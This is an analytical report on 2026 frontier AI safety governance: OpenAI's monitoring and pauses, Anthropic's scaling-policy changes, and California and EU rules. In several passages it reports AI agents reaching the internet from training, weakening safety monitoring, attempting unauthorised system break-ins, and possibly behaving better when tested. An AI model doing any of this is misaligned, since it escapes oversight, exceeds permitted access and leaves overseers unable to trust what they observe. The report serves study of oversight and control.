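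This is an oversight budget in the second sense, a limited supply of checking, and few developers have published a figure for theirs. The figure doesn't show how much protection OpenAI gets, which also depends on the monitor's catch rate. Suppose a company watches half of those 1,000 units, and its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in time to stop them. The monitoring uses 100 units and prevents 45% of the expected loss. Watching everything would use 200 units and prevent 90% of the loss, or 50% if the monitor caught only half of the harmful actions. OpenAI has published its monitoring figure and the target times, but not the monitor's miss rate or false alarm rate.

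### How the large run resumed and Astra came out

On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted to do smaller-scale training first, to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. It restarted the run ten days later and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), had by then put the new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI didn't publish results from the smaller runs or a score they had to reach, so outsiders can't check whether the evidence was good enough.

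On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that it considered Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI wrote a new test with 20 recent ones from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

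A Critical model may still be released if its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI argued that Astra's were. Two of its results compare Astra with the previous model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into off-limits systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident | 56% | 0% |

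In the first result, the miss rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, but attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's own refusals. OpenAI has separate classifiers and account monitoring to catch some of these attempts, and it gave advanced cyber access only to a small group of testers at first.

The second result concerns misbehaviour without a malicious user. OpenAI didn't give the number of tests when it announced the result, and the test copies a known incident, as the later test for GPT-6 Cyber did. Given these limits, it helps that OpenAI also monitors Astra in public use and that the monitor can stop actions that seem unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but in software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the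 task stops.

Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had begun releasing Astra to the public days earlier, about a month after first saying it couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI hasn't given the original release date, so the length of the delay is unclear. The company also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before using it more widely internally, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

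### The pause in September

The new monitoring faced a serious test on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful outside query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

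Under the 30-minute rule, the run should have ended within 42 minutes of that first query. It continued for about two hours past that deadline. The monitor sent its alert well within the target time, but a fast alert is of limited value if nothing stops the agent. OpenAI published safety case guidelines eight days later, but the automatic pause they describe wouldn't have helped because it applies only to unacknowledged alerts.

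OpenAI responded by stopping all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. Kahn points out that this was the first such incident OpenAI had reported since it announced its improved controls in August, and concludes that those controls weren't sufficient.

The pause lasted about four weeks, twice as long as the one in July. On 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access. Three days earlier, it had disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent cases. If agents can do this, a miss rate measured while the monitor is working normally will be too low, so OpenAI also needs to know how often its monitors are not working.

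### OpenAI's practice in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When it uses a model internally, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. For public use, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at a larger scale.

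According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. If the person who acknowledged the alert on 20 September had been able to do this immediately, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Most of those 16 minutes passed before the alert, so faster detection would now help more than a faster stop. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a system the company introduced on 9 November to track and stop AI workloads.

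EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers every internal use that involves tools. If the monitoring works as described, OpenAI's agents are allowed almost no unmonitored action inside the company. By this measure, OpenAI trusts them less than it did in June, even though Astra behaves better than its predecessor in tests. The reduced trust makes sense because a more capable agent can do more damage when it misbehaves, and OpenAI has learned that its earlier predictions of how agents would behave were too optimistic.

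### Whether the threshold or the incident caused the pauses

When OpenAI explained the slowdown on 18 August, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber results. News reports emphasised different causes. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, presented the slowdown as a response to an escaped model, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slower development of Astra as required by the Preparedness Framework.

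The dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident caused the two-week training pause. OpenAI began the pause in late July, but the evaluations that raised the alarm about Astra took place in the few days before 7 August. In its 1 September account, OpenAI also says it paused training after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. Fortune likewise attributes the pause to the incident, and the extra security restrictions to the evidence about Astra. Some people at OpenAI may already have suspected in July that Astra was close to Critical, but the company hasn't said so.

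The framework didn't require that pause either. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and it wasn't involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so the models that were involved had a lower rating. At that rating, the framework requires safeguards before deployment but not during development, and these agents were still in a test environment. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so its own experiments had weaker safeguards than its customers' sessions.

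The threshold did cause the narrower restrictions on Astra, including the pause in work that did not meet the new security standard and the monitoring of all Astra inference that used tools. Both causes probably contributed to the hold on the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. The September pause followed another incident, and no model crossed a new threshold then.

Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that the company would slow or stop unsafe development "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". That describes the restrictions on Astra fairly, but in July OpenAI did more than its framework required. This is to the company's credit, but nobody could have predicted it from reading the framework in June. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

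### Whether OpenAI's rules are binding

The four tests give different results for the Critical cyber threshold and for the rule that staff must pause an activity if they can't clear a flag within 30 minutes.

| Test | Critical cyber threshold | 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| People can observe the trigger | Partly | Yes, from the time of the alert |
| The consequence is fixed in advance | Partly | Yes, a pause |
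| Someone other than the beneficiary can enforce it | No | No |
| The owner has applied it when costly | Yes, as a delay | Not within the time limit on 20 September |

Experts can check whether a model builds working exploits, but they have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are "hardened". These choices hardly mattered for Astra because the evidence was so strong, but they could matter a lot for a model that succeeds against three systems and fails against seven. Incidents are easier to recognise, but outsiders may not learn of them. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs of a possible further incident on 19 and 20 September, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

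The framework also leaves room for interpretation about what must happen once a model reaches Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August OpenAI listed the kinds of controls it was introducing and let Astra work that met them continue, but it was still defining the security requirements over the following weeks. A strict reader could argue that all Astra development should have stopped until the requirements were complete. OpenAI chose the looser reading, and nobody outside the company could overrule it.

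OpenAI's board can overrule the leadership, which is a real constraint, but the board is also responsible for a company that earns money from releasing models. Outside assessors have been evaluating OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring since November, under the program described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, so outsiders may at least find out if the company ignores its own rules.

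OpenAI does best when judged by what it gave up. It held back its largest training run, delayed its strongest model and abandoned another model partway through training. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published a figure, and its losses may have been partly offset. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power by mid-September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI might have been able to serve some of those customers with computers left idle by a training pause. Still, few companies would give up four weeks of frontier training for appearances.

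### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to rivals that don't. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that by October he was explaining to them three proposals that the industry had considered, and it expresses doubt that all the frontier developers would agree on one.

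OpenAI made its own proposal in November. On the 23rd, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested limits based on a shared measure called perplexity. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they want developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

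Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of T tokens, where the model gave probability pₜ to the token that actually came at position t,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln pₜ)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. If the probability is 1 in 8, the perplexity is 8. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

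Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number, takes little compute to calculate and improves fairly smoothly as models get better. Developers would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and correct for differences in how their models split words into tokens. An independent tester could handle most of that. A more serious problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in July, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the kind of training that worried it most.

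Perplexity also has no score that naturally corresponds to human-level ability. Language models became better than people at predicting the next word years before they could do most office work. Someone would have to decide which score corresponds to a model that is, say, twice as capable as a person, and it isn't obvious what "twice as capable" would mean.

Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to the real danger, and developers could test it by planting violations and counting how many their monitors miss. A monitor would have to catch about 300 planted violations in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1%. The test should also check whether the model is stopped, because OpenAI's monitoring would have passed on 20 September if the test had only required that someone receive an alert.

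Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. It therefore can't yet bind anyone, and a developer that suspected its rivals of cheating would have little reason to keep to it. OpenAI's framework still allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

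## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from fixed commitments to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 because it worried that a careful developer might stop while careless ones carry on, the same problem that OpenAI's escape clause addresses. In the first versions of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. It now mainly promises to publish its reasoning about the risks.

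### The original rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last before the rewrite, paired each dangerous capability with protections that had to come first. Anthropic called the sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level had a deployment standard, to prevent misuse, and a security standard, to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The rule worked as follows:

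1. Anthropic fully tested a model once it was notably more capable than the last one tested. This meant either six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.
2. If the tests showed that the model was well below every threshold, ASL-2 protections were enough.
3. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and move to ASL-3.
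4. If ASL-3 wasn't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance.
5. If those measures also fell short, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

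The third step was the best part of the design because any uncertainty counted against the model. If a company acts only on proof of danger, it has a reason not to look very hard for danger.

The rule was much vaguer about more dangerous models. They would need ASL-4, which was supposed to stop governments from stealing the weights, but Anthropic left the details to a future update. It promised only to define the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them.

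Anthropic has also loosened rules it found hard to keep. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of some others. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The episode shows how easily a company can respond to a breach by changing the rule, although three days hardly matter and Anthropic had a point that rushing makes tests worse.

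### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026 the test results were no longer clear. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross it, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which was most of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

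Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that threshold along with the rule. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent.

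The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. The latest version seems to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November.

| Capability | Required by version 2.2 | Anthropic's plan in version 3.4 | Version 3.4's recommendation for all developers |
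|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping well-resourced teams develop new weapons | ASL-4 (expected) | ASL-3-strength protections, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to level 4 of the five defined by the think tank RAND |
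| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, logs of critical development work, alignment tests and published reports | Security close to RAND's level 4, and protection against insiders, including the chief executive |

Anthropic kept the commitment in the first row, which it was already meeting. In the other two rows, it changed protection against the strongest attackers from a requirement on itself to a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

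### A roadmap of public goals

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade itself publicly and to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February to get better at finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

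That is a demanding goal with a clear comparison, although Anthropic judged the result itself. Other goals were easier, including one that required only launching some ambitious security research projects. Anthropic completed that goal in April and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects. If Anthropic misses a goal, the only fixed consequence is that it must admit this publicly.

### When AI speeds up AI research

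The most important threshold in the new policy concerns automated research, because AI that speeds up its own development could bring every other danger sooner. In version 3.4, one of the two ways to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times what those staff cost.

The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

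A doubled rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. In general, at r times the normal rate,

growth in one year = 9ʳ

If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. If computing power still grew threefold, the combined gain would be 27-fold, only 1.5 times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or three times as fast as normal. This is one reason doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily meet the threshold.

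Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excludes a case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but another constraint keeps the overall pace level or slows it. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This exclusion is defensible if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

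### The threshold Anthropic met in November

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, thought this was an underestimate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2, a difference nobody could reliably measure.

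METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low at that point. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking Anthropic hadn't yet crossed the threshold. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier but didn't give the cause, so its report doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed.

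Anthropic answered it on 10 November in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, saying it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one statement is about a trend and the other about a single model.

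Acting on expectations is sensible here because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

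The determination had little immediate effect. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and the plans attached to the threshold are largely work it had already begun, such as the jailbreak research it finished in October. Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress, but under version 3.4 meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop anything.

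### Misalignment and the access Anthropic gives its models

For the risk of misalignment, Anthropic's threshold depends on how a company uses its models as well as on what they can do. A system meets it if

- people rely on it heavily;
- it has extensive access to sensitive assets;
- it has at least a moderate ability to work towards goals on its own and to deceive; and
- it could therefore plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely and that nobody could reverse.

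The same model could be below this threshold at a company that uses it to read invoices and above it at Anthropic, where it might alter its successor's training or the evidence about whether that successor is safe. This threshold comes closer than any other in the frontier policies to measuring how much unmonitored action a model is allowed. It also gives a developer another way to reduce the risk, by removing some of a model's access without making the model less capable.

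But version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to do that. Anthropic plans to use its risk reports to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the remaining risk. Providing a strong argument that the models won't commit such sabotage is a recommendation for the industry, though Anthropic expects to be able to do so.

### The August risk report

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Including internal models improves on reports tied to product launches, because Anthropic's staff may use a model heavily for months before customers get it.

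The August report covers two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Staff were already using the stronger one, "Model 2", to write software and automate engineering. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

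In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment is a safety case in all but name. It rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
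5. If known or situational misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
6. If hidden, pervasive misalignment did, they would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds a misaligned model is low.

The safeguards include isolated test environments, reviews of code changes, classifiers that block some actions, and monitoring that examines other actions afterwards. Because the sixth claim is modest, much of the case depends on the third. Anthropic has only limited confidence that it could prevent a catastrophe if a model were thoroughly and secretly misaligned.

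Anthropic supports the third claim with four pieces of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each suggests only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are fairly independent. If someone starts at even odds and each piece of evidence cuts the odds by a factor of four, four independent pieces reduce the probability from 50% to about 0.4%. If all four share one flaw and count as a single piece, the probability falls only to 20%.

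One possible shared flaw is that the models recognise tests and behave better in them. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. It also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch mistakes but provides little evidence that models like Claude are trustworthy.

The August report shows that Anthropic is willing to publish embarrassing facts. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon classifiers were off. Version 3.0 of the policy was less than six months old when the report came out, so at least part of the lapse happened under the old policy, whose fixed commitments didn't prevent it. Anthropic now promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, which gives outsiders a better chance of hearing about future lapses.

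### Who decides, and who else must agree

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and make the final decision on any model training or release plans that depend on it, though some decisions need wider agreement. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors.

| Decision | Who must agree |
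|---|---|
| A risk report and the plans based on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| The same, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk | Board and Trust as well |
| An outside review that the Trust asks for | Trust alone |
| The choice of outside reviewer | Trust, after Anthropic consults the board |
| A change to the policy | Board, after consulting the Trust |

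Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already impose. Suppose three companies each offer a model that gives terrorists a 1% chance a year of a successful attack, and having all three models is no more useful to them than having one. Withdrawing any one model leaves the risk at 1%, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk. If all three withdrew their models, that 1% risk would disappear.

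Google also allows this argument. Anthropic makes it harder to use by requiring the extra approval and a public account of how its models compare with its competitors' and how it has pushed for regulation. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to existing risk.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated research threshold, and Anthropic has redacted too much for public readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version of the report, and should comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer can criticise Anthropic's decision but can't block it.

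The November determination exposes a gap in this requirement. Anthropic has met the threshold as a company, but that judgment is based on models it expects to build, and it doesn't think Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold. It could therefore argue that it has no highly capable model yet, so no review is compulsory. It should say whether it accepts this reading before the next risk report.

Anthropic must consult the Trust about changes to the policy, but the Trust can't veto them. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they act together.

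### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay AI development, both of which depend on other companies.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
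| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise makes sense because a company with a clear lead can wait without falling behind. The second would help if the whole industry became careful, but it no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless. For both promises, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

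Neither promise seems to cover the present situation. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". That rules out a comfortable lead, and nobody has shown that every competitor has its risks under control. A promise to slow down would be most useful when companies with uneven safeguards are competing closely.

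### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's defenders argue that the old policy was never as binding as people thought. The company could always revise it, and had warned from the start that it might give up key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of deception, but it also means that the original rule wasn't binding in the sense used here, because Anthropic could waive it.

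Anthropic also gave up the rule early. It worried about pausing while reckless rivals pulled ahead, but by its own account that situation had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the old commitments until it did, and stated what evidence about its rivals would justify dropping them.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI values the roadmap and risk reports for their transparency, though both rely heavily on what Anthropic reports about itself. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

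GovAI is right that outsiders are better off knowing what a company will really do. But a strict promise can change what a company does before anyone tests the promise. Anthropic counts this among the old policy's successes, saying that a hard requirement was a "forcing function" that made teams prepare safeguards in time. The roadmap is meant to have the same effect, but missing a roadmap goal doesn't delay a model.

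The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the safest commitment in the industry didn't last once it became a disadvantage. Anthropic closed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month as the policy rewrite, and by May investors valued it at $965 billion. The timing shows how much more a pause would cost now than in 2023. It isn't evidence of bad faith, and the post accepts that nobody had to lie.

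### The delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

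*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these as voluntary first steps towards laws that Amodei would like to see. He still considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow down enough to manage the risks. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had inferred from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own. The delay is good evidence against the strongest form of that view. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

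Version 3.4 does not seem to have required the delay. Anthropic had reserved the right to pause whenever it saw fit, and it used that right here. OpenAI was also more cautious than its policy required when it paused in July.

The four tests give the following results for the old and new policies:

| Test | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People can observe the trigger | Partly, and doubt counted as crossing | Partly, because the research threshold depends on forecasts and an estimated baseline |
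| The consequence is fixed in advance | Yes for ASL-3, no for ASL-4 | Yes for publishing reports, mostly no for stopping work |
| Someone other than the beneficiary can enforce it | No | Slightly, through the Trust's say over outside reviews and marginal-risk decisions |
| The owner has applied it when costly | Unknown, since it led to no publicly known pause | Unknown, since the November delay was voluntary |

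Version 2.2 does better on the first two tests, and a rule that meets them can produce results Anthropic didn't expect. Version 3.4 does a little better on the third and gives outsiders far more to read. Neither version would let anyone outside Anthropic stop a training run.

Amodei also announced an experimental rule with a clearer consequence. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the company trained one such model every three months, each would be unavailable for this research for about 15% of the time before the next, though Anthropic could continue the research with older models. The delay is small, but anyone at Anthropic could easily check whether the company had observed it. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. The 14-day rule would be hard to avoid only if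 Anthropic defined in advance which models advance the frontier.

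## Laws and outside examiners that could enforce thresholds

Anthropic's November delay and OpenAI's July pause both went beyond what their own policies required, and nobody outside either company could have ordered them. A law can make a developer publish its thresholds, hold it to the ones it has published, or set the thresholds directly. Publication gives outsiders something to check. Penalties discourage developers from breaking their published rules, but a developer can avoid them by promising very little, unless the government sets the threshold.

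California and the European Union require publication and can punish developers that depart from what they published. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further and let a regulator block a model.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

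The Act refers to unmonitored action more directly than most laws do. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight".

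A large developer must

1. publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds, assesses models against them and responds, and then comply with that framework;
2. publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new frontier model;
3. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
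4. report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; and
5. avoid materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance.

Under SB 53, a developer sets its own thresholds and can change them later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can therefore change these thresholds almost as easily as voluntary ones, though ignoring them is harder.

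The penalty for departing from the framework is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum was $10 million before late amendments, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone would hardly influence its decision to release a model. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules might matter more.

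Legislators also dropped a requirement that outside auditors check each year whether developers follow their own safety protocols. The California Assembly had planned to start these audits in 2030. Without them, the state depends heavily on employees to report violations. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but a late amendment removed protection for contractors.

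*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies know their models best, so the state lets them design their own precautions and tries to verify what they report. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special obligations for models that pose "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can meet the obligations by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who wrote its chapter on safety and security, call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.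 The obligations are compulsory, however, so a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

The Code is stricter than SB 53 about how a developer defines acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must compare their risk estimates with criteria they set beforehand. The criteria include risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. A developer may release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level.

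Suppose a developer decides in March not to release a model that can break into more than two of ten test networks without first adding a specified safeguard. In June its new model breaks into four. Under the Code, the developer can't then decide that four is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues saw this as the advantage of writing down a risk limit in advance.

But the developer still chooses the level. A rival could set its limit at eight networks and release a more dangerous model while following the same Code. The procedure is useful because it holds each company to its own limit, but it doesn't ensure that the limit is safe.

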